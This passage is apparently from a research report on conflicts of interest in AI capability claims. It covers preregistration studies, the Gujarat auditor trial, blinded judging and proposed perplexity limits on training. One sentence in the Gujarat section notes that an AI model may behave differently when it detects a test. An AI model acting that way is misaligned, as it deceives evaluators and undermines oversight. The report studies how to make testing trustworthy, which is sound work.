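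These ties can affect a result even if nobody alters a score. A company that sells both tests and training data learns which answers score well on its test and could sell customers similar exercises. Those customers' models would do better, and an independent re-run would reproduce the higher scores. An evaluator can also please a client by choosing tests on which the client's models do well, or by delaying an unfavourable report.

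A commercial tie doesn't prove that any of this happened. Epoch AI published a score of about 10% for o3 even though OpenAI was its client, so its stake evidently didn't prevent an embarrassing result. An evaluator with many competing customers has less reason to favour one of them, and would lose them all if they stopped trusting its rankings. It still has reason to defend its own test, because a benchmark people consider flawed is hard to sell.

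Early access to a model can give an evaluator a stake in the result, even without payment. The developer decides who may test a model before its release, and an evaluator who publishes harsh results may worry about losing access to the next one. Marcus complained that enthusiasts had early access to GPT-6 Astra while sceptics did not. If so, the first independent opinions came from people OpenAI had chosen. However, ARC Prize was among the early testers, and it published both the unflattering score and the flattering one.

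Experts who comment on a dispute may have similar ties. Vincent Sunn Chen told Forlini that benchmark scores often shift in the final hours before a launch. He leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, which sells data to AI developers. His explanation is plausible, and he also called for companies to report what has changed when they revise a score. Readers should know about the connection, but it is no reason to dismiss his argument.

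### Why disputes cannot give a rate of bias

Case reports leave out most claims that outsiders quietly confirmed, as well as false claims that nobody checked. OpenAI made the disputed claim in three of the five cases, but that doesn't show that it exaggerates more than other developers, since its models are famous and outsiders test them quickly.

The share of disputes that involve bias can be a misleading guide to how common bias is among all capability claims. Suppose a stake in the result has distorted 50 of 1,000 claims, or 5%, and a fifth of those 50 lead to public disputes. If 1% of the 950 sound claims also lead to disputes, because of a confusing harness or a critic's mistake, there will be ten disputes over distorted claims and nine or ten over sound ones, so about half will involve bias. If 5% of the sound claims lead to disputes, that share falls to about 17%, even though 5% of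 all claims are still distorted.

Even with a complete list of disputes, readers could disagree about how many changed a conclusion. The o3 score was misleading about the released model but may have been accurate for the December version. GPT-6 Astra led on both harnesses, but its advantage over Opus 5 was less than half as large on equal terms.

There is also usually no neutral ruling on the same evidence. Epoch AI tested a different version of o3 than OpenAI did, and no official coordinator is known to have marked OpenAI's Olympiad proofs. Researchers would have to estimate the rate of bias by drawing a random sample of claims before anyone had complained about them and having neutral testers check every one with the same model and rules.

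## Preregistration: what fixing the rules in advance has achieved

Several of the benchmark disputes arose because nobody had said beforehand which harness, effort setting or model version would count. Preregistration is meant to prevent such disputes. AI testers have only begun using it, but researchers in medicine, psychology and economics have used it for years. In those fields it seems to reduce selective reporting when the plan is detailed, or when a journal has promised to publish whatever the researchers find. Registration with neither achieves much less, and researchers often depart from their plans without saying so.

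### How a fixed plan removes discretion

Suppose a clinical trial of a useless drug measures 12 outcomes, such as deaths, strokes and blood pressure. Each has a 2.5% chance of showing a statistically significant benefit by luck. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.975¹² ≈ 26%

Researchers who choose their main outcome after seeing the results can report a success about a quarter of the time. Having to name it in advance lowers that chance to 2.5%. A developer that runs 12 benchmarks and advertises the best result has the same freedom as researchers who choose afterwards.

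Registered reports restrict discretion further. A journal reviews the question and methods before the researchers collect any data, and promises to publish the paper whatever the result, as long as they follow the plan, so it cannot favor exciting results. Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot (2019), in *Registered reports*, trace the idea to the parapsychologist Martin Johnson, who introduced a version of it at the European Journal of Parapsychology in the mid-1970s.

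Researchers keep some discretion under either system. They still choose the question, so a developer could register only tests on which it expects its model to do well. They may also plan for experts to mark the proofs without specifying how strictly. Anyone who can get results quickly and privately can look at them before registering, which is much easier with a benchmark run that takes an afternoon than with a heart trial that lasts five years.

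### Heart trials before and after registration

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). None of the 30 trials that appeared before 2000 had been registered before publication, and 17 of them (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. All 25 later trials had been registered, and only two (8%) found a benefit.

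Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations. The later trials did not make benefits harder to find by comparing new drugs with effective older ones more often, since 64% of them used a placebo, compared with 60% of the earlier trials. Of the 25 later trials, 23 had some industry support, which should have made positive results more common. Unpublished failures are also an unlikely explanation, because researchers publish most trials of this size.

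Another possibility, judging from the list of trials, is that the later ones had harder targets. More than half of the earlier trials measured things like blood pressure or the width of an artery, which a drug can improve without preventing any heart attacks. Most later trials counted deaths or events such as heart attacks and strokes.

| Main outcome | Benefit found, before 2000 | Benefit found, 2000 onwards |
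|---|---|---|
| Deaths or clinical events | 7 of 14 | 1 of 21 |
| Other measures | 10 of 16 | 1 of 4 |
| All trials | 17 of 30 | 2 of 25 |

The decline is just as clear among trials that counted deaths and clinical events, so harder targets don't explain it.

Two other explanations are harder to dismiss. Ordinary care for heart patients improved, which left less for a new treatment to add, and the NHLBI became directly involved in nearly 80% of its trials. Because every later trial had registered and no earlier one had, the data cannot separate the effect of registration from the effects of anything else that changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin decline to call the link causal.

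Many of the later trials also registered after they had begun. Twelve of the 25 received their first funding before 1997, the year of the law that created the registry. Registration could still have stopped their researchers from switching outcomes at the end, but it cannot have influenced how they designed the trials.

Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the main one, which is the best evidence that registration mattered. If the researchers had been free to present that measure as the main outcome, 12 to 14 trials (48% to 56%) could have reported success, close to the rate before 2000. This shows how much room there was for selection, but not how often the earlier researchers took advantage of it.

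### Registered reports in psychology

The contrast in psychology is just as large. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel et al., 2021) compared the 71 registered reports published in psychology by November 2018 with a random sample of 152 standard papers that tested hypotheses. It found that 96% of the standard papers reported support for their first hypothesis, compared with only 44% of the registered reports.

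Journals' preference for positive results is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Suppose 100 studies produce 44 positive results and 56 negative ones, and journals publish all the positive ones. For 96% of published results to be positive, journals would have to publish only about two of the 56 negative ones (44/46). Researchers probably also turned some negative results into positive ones. They could do this by p-hacking (trying different analyses until one is statistically significant) or by presenting a hypothesis they thought of afterwards as their original one.

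The two groups may also have tested different kinds of hypotheses. Somebody who doubts an idea has good reason to choose a format that guarantees a negative result will be published. Poor studies could also produce more negative results, but registered reports don't seem to be worse than standard papers. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a comparison in which 353 researchers reviewed 29 registered reports and 57 standard papers on similar topics. The reviewers rated the registered reports' methods as much more rigorous, and they didn't rate the standard papers higher on any of 19 criteria.

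Preregistration without guaranteed publication looks less effective. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) matched 193 preregistered psychology studies, none of them registered reports, with 193 similar studies that were not preregistered. The share of positive results was almost identical, at 69% for the preregistered studies and 68% for the others. The preregistered studies had larger samples, which make real effects easier to detect and so could have hidden a fall in false positives. Adjusting for sample size made no difference, however.

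However, the way the researchers counted results may have hidden a benefit of preregistration. They counted only the hypotheses in the plan for preregistered studies, but nearly every result for the others. Minor results are probably positive less often than main ones, so including them could have lowered the share of positive results in the studies that weren't preregistered. If the two groups really do have similar shares, the promise to publish accomplishes more than the plan does.

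The amount of detail in a plan also matters, according to *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (Brodeur, Cook and colleagues, 2024). The study covered 15,992 test statistics from 314 articles on randomised trials in 15 leading economics journals. Registration alone did not reduce signs of p-hacking, such as a surplus of results that are only just significant. The economists' main registry requires only an outline, and just 44 of the 83 preregistered articles had a pre-analysis plan, which specifies the hypotheses the researchers will test and how they will test them.

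Articles with an analysis plan fixed in advance showed less p-hacking around the 5% threshold. Careful researchers may be more likely to write such a plan, so making plans compulsory might achieve less than this suggests. Still, the result fits the theory that bias grows with discretion, because a vague plan leaves most choices open.

### Plans that researchers don't follow

Even a detailed plan does little if researchers can ignore it unnoticed. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked every trial that five leading medical journals published during six weeks in late 2015. All five journals endorsed a standard that lets researchers change their outcomes if they disclose the change. Of the 67 trials, 58 (87%) broke it. On average, researchers added 5.4 outcomes per trial without declaring them.

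The 87% includes minor discrepancies as well as serious ones. Researchers correctly reported 76% of the main outcomes they had specified, and 13 trials (19%) left out at least one. Undeclared changes are not necessarily biased, and Goldacre and colleagues did not assess which way the changes pushed the results. A 2015 review they cite found discrepancies in the main outcomes of a median of 31% of trials across earlier studies. Eight of those studies looked at statistical significance and found that the switches favoured significant results in half the trials.

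Exposing a discrepancy did not always lead to a correction. Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a letter about each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23. The New England Journal of Medicine and the Journal of the American Medical Association rejected every letter they received. Journals also have a stake, since a published correction suggests that their editors and reviewers missed something. Checking each trial took the team between one and seven hours, so few readers will do it themselves.

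Psychologists depart from their plans about as often. *Comparing dream to reality* (Claesen, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) examined 27 studies from *Psychological Science* articles with preregistration badges. Two studies followed their plans completely, one disclosed all its changes, and the other 24 each had at least one undisclosed change. Some departures are trivial, as when one team mistakenly tested 81 children instead of 80 and said so. But 12 studies had undisclosed changes to the rules for excluding participants, and 13 had undisclosed changes to the statistical analysis. Either kind of change can turn a negative result into a positive one.

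Claesen and colleagues excluded another 11 plans because they could not tell which version was final or because the plan lacked basic details. *The potential of preregistration in psychology* (van den Akker, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) found the same two weaknesses, missing detail and undisclosed changes, in a much larger sample of 300 studies. *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* found that only four manuscripts (28%) kept to the plan or disclosed every change.

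### Preregistered tests of AI

Reuel and colleagues included a field for a preregistration link in the database behind *Evaluation Cards*, and it is empty for all 635 benchmarks. Some preregistrations may be missing, because the field is part of the database's own format and its sources may not supply such links. But preregistration is clearly not a routine part of reporting AI results.

In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues propose a protocol for preregistering AI evaluations. Testers work through six phases: setting goals, designing the evaluation, planning the project, collecting data, analysing it and drawing conclusions. Before collecting data, they submit their plan to a repository that records the date. They may revise the plan along the way if they document the changes. After drawing conclusions, they add a final report that explains any departures from the plan.

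Testers can also keep the registration private or show it only to a regulator or review board. That makes sense for tests of dangerous abilities, but it prevents other people from checking whether the developer kept to the plan. Carro and colleagues illustrate the protocol with five existing studies and one hypothetical case, so they have not shown that it changes what testers report. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) describes an earlier protocol and a trial of it with six PhD students. Five of them saw clear value in the protocol, but their opinions are weak evidence that it reduces bias.

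A developer could keep its plan secret and still prove when it wrote the plan by publishing a cryptographic hash, a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters the document. Manifund's *PRML*, a funding appeal for a tool that makes such commitments checkable, says adoption is close to zero. This method also doesn't stop a developer from publishing hashes for 20 different plans and later revealing only the plan that produced the best score.

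A few studies of language models were preregistered in 2026. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) examined Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It fixed its predictions, passing criteria, exact prompts and judging scripts in advance. Its software stopped a run if the company's server returned a different version of the model from the one specified. These rules and checks removed most of the choices that caused trouble in the benchmark disputes.

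Preregistration still left room for chance and biased judges. Each model had only five attempts at each scenario, and a model with a 50% chance of passing each attempt would pass at least four of the five about 19% of the time. The judges were language models from the Claude and GPT families, which also included two of the three models under test.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) prevents researchers from looking at the results before they register. After a pilot with 14 existing models, the researchers registered a protocol on 25 March 2026 for models that four companies had yet to release, with rules for which would be eligible. Grok 4.20, the first to qualify, provided the main test, and five later models showed whether the result persisted. Outsiders can copy this method easily, but it offers less protection when developers test their own models,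 because their staff can try a model long before its release.

A registration date is informative only if it precedes the results. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent AI capabilities, lists its departures from its plan and says the plan was registered before the manuscript appeared online. But researchers can finish an analysis months before they post a paper, so that timing alone doesn't show that the plan preceded the results.

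Even conscientious researchers may have to change a plan many times. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026), an audit of how the evaluation method affects the ranking of prediction models, logged 147 amendments to its own plan and kept every negative result. Such a log is more reassuring than a paper that mentions no changes, because readers can check whether the amendments favoured the researchers.

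Nobody appears to have compared scores from preregistered AI tests with scores from ordinary ones, so the effect of preregistration on developers' bias is unknown. In theory, a developer that promises to publish the average of five runs, and keeps its promise, gives up roughly the 2.9 points it could have gained by publishing the best. It can still benefit from choosing a favourable benchmark or harness before it registers.

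### Changing a forecasting question after betting begins

Forecasters already use a form of preregistration, because they publish a question's resolution criteria before anyone bets. Accrue's *Best AI model on April 17?* reproduces a rule that specifies the leaderboard, the column, the display setting, the exact time when the ranking counts and the tiebreak. Accrue's *Best AI model on May 8?* has a different column and tiebreak. Changing the rules between questions does no harm, since traders can read the new rules before they bet.

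Criteria written in advance can still be unclear. Before the 2026 Super Bowl, traders on Kalshi and Polymarket bet on who would perform. The rapper Cardi B appeared briefly during the half-time show, dancing and mouthing lyrics without a microphone. Steptoe's *It's Not on the House* reports that Polymarket counted this as a performance, while Kalshi read its terms more conservatively. Both companies had published their criteria beforehand, but neither had specified whether an appearance like this counted as performing.

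When a gap like this appears during trading, the platform can publish a clarification, which gives someone new discretion over a question that was supposed to be fixed. Polymarket Guide's *Polymarket Clarification* describes a dispute in which "Yes" shares cost 90 cents and many users were asking for guidance on ambiguous wording. Polymarket issued a note, and the price fell to 55 cents. A trader with 1,000 Yes shares lost $350 on paper. Anyone who knew about the note beforehand could have made $350 by selling 1,000 shares at 90 cents and buying them back at 55.

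By then, whoever wrote the note could see which traders each reading would help. The chosen reading may have been the best one available, and some traders welcomed it, but nobody could check whether the writer had a stake. According to Polymarket Guide, users complained that little was known about who writes these notes, and accused one trader of asking for clarifications only when they would benefit him. The note didn't end the dispute, because it relied on precedent and didn't specify how the market should resolve.

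Polymarket published its note on the Strategy bitcoin market after the event traders were arguing about, as it did in the market on Trump and Xi. Value the Markets' *Polymarket Faces Manipulation Allegations Over Bitcoin Betting Dispute* reports one trader's complaint that the note added a requirement that wasn't in the original rules. The trader had bet heavily on Yes, so he had a stake in that reading too.

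Prediction-market questions about AI are especially likely to need clarification, because benchmark owners correct test questions and revise scoring while bets are open, as ARC Prize and Epoch AI both did. The question's author can state in advance whether the old or the new version counts. If the criteria don't specify this, the platform could apply its clarification only to later bets and settle earlier ones at the last price before the dispute. The author could then no longer influence existing bets, but traders who expected a dispute would have a reason to push the price in their favour beforehand.

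## Independent judges: field trials and their use in AI testing

Preregistration limits the choices of testers who have a stake in the result, but they still run the test. The alternative is to have someone without a stake run it, and a tester's independence depends largely on who hires them. The best evidence on this comes from a field trial in India, where researchers changed the terms on which pollution auditors worked, then compared the auditors' reports with independent measurements.

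### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential to pollute must send the regulator a yearly audit with pollution readings. Each factory normally chooses and pays its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) randomly moved about half of 473 factories to a different system for two years (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*).

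Under the new system, the researchers randomly assigned each factory an auditor, whom it had to accept. The auditor received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central pool instead of from the factory. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, and the researchers called these repeat measurements back-checks. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the worst quarter earned 35,000.

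To see how accurate audits were under the old system, the researchers also had the colleges check a sample of factories that still hired their own auditors. The auditors had reported about 85% of readings there as within the legal limit, but only about 56% of the back-check readings were. Many of the auditors' false readings were just below the limit. For airborne particles, 73% of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-checks.

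The new system cut the excess from 29 points to about five, a reduction of roughly 80%, but it didn't end false reporting. Auditors still put 39% of their particle readings just below the limit, while only 14% of back-check readings fell there.

Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once. The same firm was about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new rules, so the improvement came from the incentives and not from more honest firms joining the scheme. This is unusually direct evidence from outside a laboratory that a stake in the result can change a ruling.

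The factories responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the factories under the new system. This estimate is less certain than the effect on reports, because much of the reduction came from a few very dirty factories. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings lowers it to 0.11. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the factories that cleaned up were the ones far above the limit, for which the regulator reserved its harshest penalties.

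### Why the trial can't say which change worked

Every factory in the new system got the whole package, because the sample was too small to test each part separately. The parts also depend on each other. If factories still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring auditors work, even with occasional back-checks. Auditors assigned at random but paid too little would have to skip measurements. With a higher fee but no back-checks, auditors could skip the measurements and keep the money.

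There are hints about the separate effects of accuracy pay and back-checks. When accuracy pay began, the pollution levels that auditors reported under the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to those reported under the old one. But the researchers introduced this pay for everyone in the new system at once and reassigned the auditors that same month, so the rise could have another cause. Under the old system, auditors reported more accurately if they had recently had a back-check. That suggests the risk of being caught matters by itself, though Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative.

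The trial shows that accreditation achieved little under the old system. Auditors already needed technical qualifications and a certificate that they renewed every two years. They could audit a factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report. But factories paid an average of 24,000 rupees for an audit, when a proper one would typically have cost about 40,000. Evidently, many auditors skipped some of the readings as a result. Governments could license AI auditors as they license accountants, but if developers still hired them and chose the cheapest, the result might be similar.

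### What the four changes would mean for AI

Factories wanted low readings, and AI developers may likewise want low scores on tests of dangerous abilities. On benchmarks they advertise, developers have an incentive to score high instead, but the same remedies apply.

Under random assignment, a regulator or industry body would keep a list of qualified evaluators and draw one for each model. The developer could object to an evaluator who works for a competitor, but not to one who was harsh last time. Evaluators would also have less fear of losing future work, since a harsh report would not affect the next draw.

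Developers could still provide the money through a levy that goes into a common pool, as long as the judge's fee doesn't depend on the result or on the developer's satisfaction. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the first agency had more business at stake. The fee must also cover the work. A fee of $10,000, for example, would not have paid for GPT-6 Astra's $26,098 run on ARC-AGI-3.

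For back-checks, a second evaluator would repeat a random sample of the tests. If each result has an independent 20% chance of being repeated and an evaluator falsifies ten, there is an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) that at least one of the ten will be repeated. Back-checks suit AI tests better than factory pollution tests, because a factory's pollution changes from week to week while a stored model stays the same. The second evaluator needs the same stored version of the model, and the first must record the harness and settings.

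Accuracy pay is harder to transfer to AI testing. In Gujarat, both measurements were of the same physical quantity. Two AI evaluators who use the same faulty harness will agree and earn the bonus. If the test requires judgment, the evaluators will also earn more by predicting each other's opinions, which is the weakness of Schelling-point voting. Accuracy pay therefore works better for mistakes in running a test than for disputes over which test to run.

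Auditors in the trial could largely count on access because the regulator could close a factory that didn't submit an audit, although about 30% still failed to submit one each year. But AI developers can usually refuse to let anyone test an unreleased model. Factories also knew when the auditor was coming and could turn down their boilers that day. An AI model may likewise behave differently if it detects a test, so even an independent evaluator with full access can get a misleading result.

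AI regulators would also find it harder than Gujarat's to spot false reports from the figures alone. Gujarat had thousands of pollution readings, enough to reveal the cluster just under the limits. If a developer releases only four models a year, all four could score just under a threshold by chance.

### Who tests AI models now

The table compares existing arrangements with two ways of using licensed auditors, neither of which is yet routine for AI.

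| Arrangement | Who picks the tester | Who pays | Who re-runs a sample | Who controls access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside tester invited by the developer | Developer | Developer, donors or both | Usually nobody | Developer |
| Government institute | Government | Taxpayers | Usually nobody | Developer, until release |
| Owner of a private test | Test owner | Owner, donors or clients | Usually nobody | Developer, until release |
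| Licensed auditor, old Gujarat rules | Developer | Developer | Nobody | The law |
| Licensed auditor, trial rules | Random draw | Central pool | Second tester | The law |

Invited testers can learn things that nobody else outside the company knows. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of a risk report that Anthropic published in February 2026. According to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR received a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. It tried to mark every conclusion that relied on unpublished evidence, so that readers would know which ones they couldn't check for themselves.

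Developers' own reports have a similar limitation. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive as saying of his company's reports, which run to hundreds of pages, that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". The remark comes from *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay that argues for evaluators who work inside AI companies. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic has agreed to this. OpenAI has begun a similar pilot with Apollo Research, another evaluator.

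An evaluator inside the company can notice what a report leaves out, and permanent access reduces the worry that the company will end access after a harsh finding. But the company still grants access voluntarily, and no second tester checks the evaluator's work. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would require outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. Depending on the details, access could then be controlled by law rather than by the developer.

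Government institutes don't need a developer's fee, but they may have political interests, as CAISI may when it compares Chinese models with American ones. They also need the developer's cooperation to test a model before release. The US standards agency NIST had more control in an older programme of face recognition tests, where it ran every company's software in the same environment on images the companies had never seen. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, uses this programme as an example of how to keep questions private while publishing the test's purpose and methods. Outsiders can then judge whether the test measures what it is supposed to, but nobody can study the questions in advance.

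Private questions are difficult to protect when the model runs on its developer's servers, because the developer receives each question the first time anyone asks it and can store it. FrontierMath's planned holdout set had the same limitation. The evaluator can replace the questions regularly, rely on the developer's promise not to keep them, or run the model on the evaluator's own machines, which would require the developer to hand over its most valuable files.

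Independent authors can also bias a test without meaning to. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) objects that the organisers of Humanity's Last Exam kept only questions that five chosen models had failed. Suppose two equally good models each answer half of all questions correctly, and their successes are independent. If the author removes every question the first model got right, the first model scores zero on the rest and the second still scores 50%. A comparison between them would be worthless, even though the author favoured neither.

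### Blinding the judges

Even an independent evaluator may have opinions about particular companies. The bias in the medical trials is a good reason to hide which model produced an answer, as First Proof did. Different people should remove the models' names and mark the answers, and the marks should be final before anyone reveals the names.

Removing the name doesn't always hide the source. Chatbot Arena hides models' names, but *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2025) shows that a voter can ask a model who made it. Answers also differ in length, layout and recurring phrases, which an experienced judge may recognise.

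Markers can favour a model because it shares their taste, even when they don't recognise the model. At a company that sells training data and also ranks models, as Scale AI does, the same experts may write example answers and later judge models trained on them. Bansal and Maini simulated two such companies, using GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in place of human experts. They trained one copy of a small model on GPT-4o's answers and another on Claude's, then had GPT-4o and Claude each compare the two copies' responses to 805 requests.

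| Judge | Preferred the copy trained on GPT-4o's answers | Preferred the copy trained on Claude's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 407 | 396 |
| Claude | 314 | 489 |

Each copy did better with the judge that had supplied its training data. The paper reports a bias of 12.9% for GPT-4o and 10.5% for Claude, and suggests that the difference may reflect how the two judges evaluate. But both percentages come from the same gap of 93 preferences (407 − 314 and 489 − 396), divided by different totals. The experiment had no neutral judge, so the bias could come mostly from GPT-4o, mostly from Claude or equally from both. Even so, the result suggests that hiding names may not be enough to prevent bias, although human experts may behave differently from language models.

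Prescribing a format for every entrant in advance is safer than having editors rewrite all the answers in one style, because editors might repair a gap in a proof or introduce a new one. An evaluator can also use markers who have never written training data for any of the developers, and ask all markers to declare their financial ties.

Mixing human and AI work deals with a different prejudice, for or against AI in general. If half of the proofs in a test come from people and the markers don't know which ones, they have to apply one standard to both. The human proofs must be new, or the markers may recognise them. The organiser can also include some proofs with known errors, to see how many each marker misses.

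After the marking, the organiser should ask the markers to guess whether a human or an AI wrote each proof. With 50 human and 50 AI proofs, a marker who can't tell them apart will guess about 50 correctly. More than 60 correct guesses would be good evidence that the marker could recognise the source from the style. The organiser could then no longer rely on the blinding, although the marks might still be unbiased.

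Sealed answers protect against changes to the answer key. Wohnig and colleagues propose that test authors publish cryptographic hashes of their questions and answers before a test, and later reveal a random part for others to check. But a hash can't show that the original answers were correct, and FrontierMath's flawed answers could have been sealed the same way.

### Declaring artificial general intelligence

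A contract between OpenAI and Microsoft once made a great deal of money depend on a vague capability claim. Microsoft had invested in OpenAI in return for a share of its revenue and a licence to its technology. The licence excluded artificial general intelligence (AGI), and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had achieved it. OpenAI would thus have judged the claim alone, using vague criteria and with a stake in the result, which is the combination most prone to bias according to theory.

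On 28 October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. OpenAI would keep sharing its revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified one, which gave OpenAI a reason to want verification and Microsoft a reason not to. The announcement didn't say who would choose the experts or what test they would apply. If each company had picked half of the panel, it might have resembled an American court case in which each side hires its own psychologists.

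The companies revised the contract again in April 2026. OpenAI's payments now continue until 2030 whatever its technology achieves, up to a fixed total, so a declaration of AGI no longer decides when they end. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products lasts until 2032. Setting a date removed the companies' stake in that declaration, which is more reliable than finding judges who can resist such a stake. A fixed date works for sharing revenue but not for safety rules, which have to depend on what a model can do.

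### Limits that AI companies would measure themselves

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a safety rule of this kind. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers agree on limits to their models' capabilities, and not cross each limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, also argues for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, replies that evolving limits amount to no limits.

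Pachocki mainly uses perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token of a text after pretraining, its first stage of training. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which falls as models improve. If the logarithm is natural, as it usually is, a loss of 0.99 means the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 37%, and a loss of 0.70 means about 50%. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when its models began to solve open mathematical problems. Pachocki expects further major abilities at 0.68 to 0.70.

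Under such a limit, a developer would benefit from appearing less capable, because it could keep training while a competitor that measured honestly would have to stop. Each developer currently calculates its loss on its own private code, and OpenAI's essays don't name anyone outside the companies to check the figure. A developer could report a higher loss by measuring on messier code, which is harder to predict, or by testing a version from before the end of training.

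The developer's choice of tokens also affects the loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 800. If one divides the passage into 800 tokens and the other into 1,000, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.8, and the second looks much more capable. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models would seem closer to any fixed limit. Near a limit, even a tiny change could matter. A model with a loss per token of 0.69 would reach 0.70 if it divided the same text into 1.4% fewer tokens and predicted it equally well.

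Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published his company's loss figures in reply. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but objects to using it alone as a limit, because it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later training stage that rewards good results. According to The Rupture Brief, Kaplan's figures give GPT-4o and o1 almost the same loss, about 0.904, but scores of 127 and 142.5 on an index of capabilities, so a limit on loss would have treated the two models as equal. Kaplan also warns that developers could game the measure and would respond to the limit by doing more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

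Kaplan also has a stake, because a simple limit on loss per token would restrict Anthropic sooner. But anyone can check that GPT-4o and o1 differ in ability, and other evidence supports the objection. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that models with the same perplexity still improved about half as fast as the best open-weight models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the result also applies to the leading companies' models, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov isn't sure the result applies to them, especially if a limit led companies to put all their effort into the later stages.

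An outside evaluator could fix the measurement problems more easily than the reinforcement learning problem. The evaluator would write new text that no developer had seen, run every company's model on it, and divide the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens. The evaluator would also need training records to confirm that each company had handed over its latest model. A separate limit on general capabilities could cover reinforcement learning, but tests of those capabilities leave more to the tester's discretion. Kaplan suggests independent testers and evaluators inside the companies, and thinks scrutiny by regulators might deter cheating.

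Somebody must also decide when a company may cross a limit. Pachocki's example of a sufficient safeguard is a successor to today's method of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning. Whether a new method is good enough is much harder to define than whether a loss is below 0.70, and every developer waiting at the limit would want the method approved. Independent judges therefore matter even more for that decision than for the measurement.

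The developers' conflicting interests could lead them to check each other's results. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki acknowledging that OpenAI gave competitors a clearer view of its progress by publishing its figures. A company that has stopped at a limit has good reason to examine a competitor's figures and challenge suspicious ones. But if all the leading companies want to continue, none of them has much reason to object to a generous reading of the rules.

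### What independence costs

The Gujarat auditors' fee under the new system was almost double what factories normally paid, and the back-checks cost extra. Repeating a random fifth of AI test runs would add about 20% to the computing cost. That added cost is small for a company that spends billions on training, but it could be a lot for a university group.

Delay is the larger burden of independent testing. If a company releases a model every two months, a two-week test takes up a quarter of that time, and a competitor that skips the test gains two weeks. A rule that requires every company to test removes that advantage. Checking an advertised benchmark score doesn't have to delay the release, because the developer can publish its own figure, labelled as provisional, and add the independent one later. But a test of dangerous abilities has to come before the release, or in some cases before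 the company's own staff use the model.

Expertise is the hardest thing to secure, because the people who best understand advanced models mostly work for or alongside the companies that make them. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), for example, has co-authors from OpenAI and Anthropic. Such cooperation probably makes Apollo a better evaluator, and it doesn't show that Apollo's rulings are biased. But if a regulator excluded everyone with such ties, there might be very few qualified people left to choose from at random.

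A regulator could have the developer's engineers explain the settings and point out faults in the harness before anyone sees a score, then have an evaluator from the pool run the test and decide what to publish. Even with random assignment and a central pool, evaluators could hope for a job at the company they are judging, which may pay far more than their current employer does. A waiting period before they could take such a job would reduce this stake, but could also discourage good people from becoming evaluators.

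## Automated resolution: how well software and language models settle claims

Three kinds of software can settle a claim. A data feed supplies a number, such as the price of bitcoin at noon, and the contract pays out according to that number. A checking program tests whether an answer is right, for example by running code. An LLM resolver reads evidence and applies written criteria, as a human judge would. Software has no financial or career stake in the result, and each kind takes some discretion away from people. But someone with a stake may still be able to choose the software or change what it measures.

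### Moving the price that settles a bet

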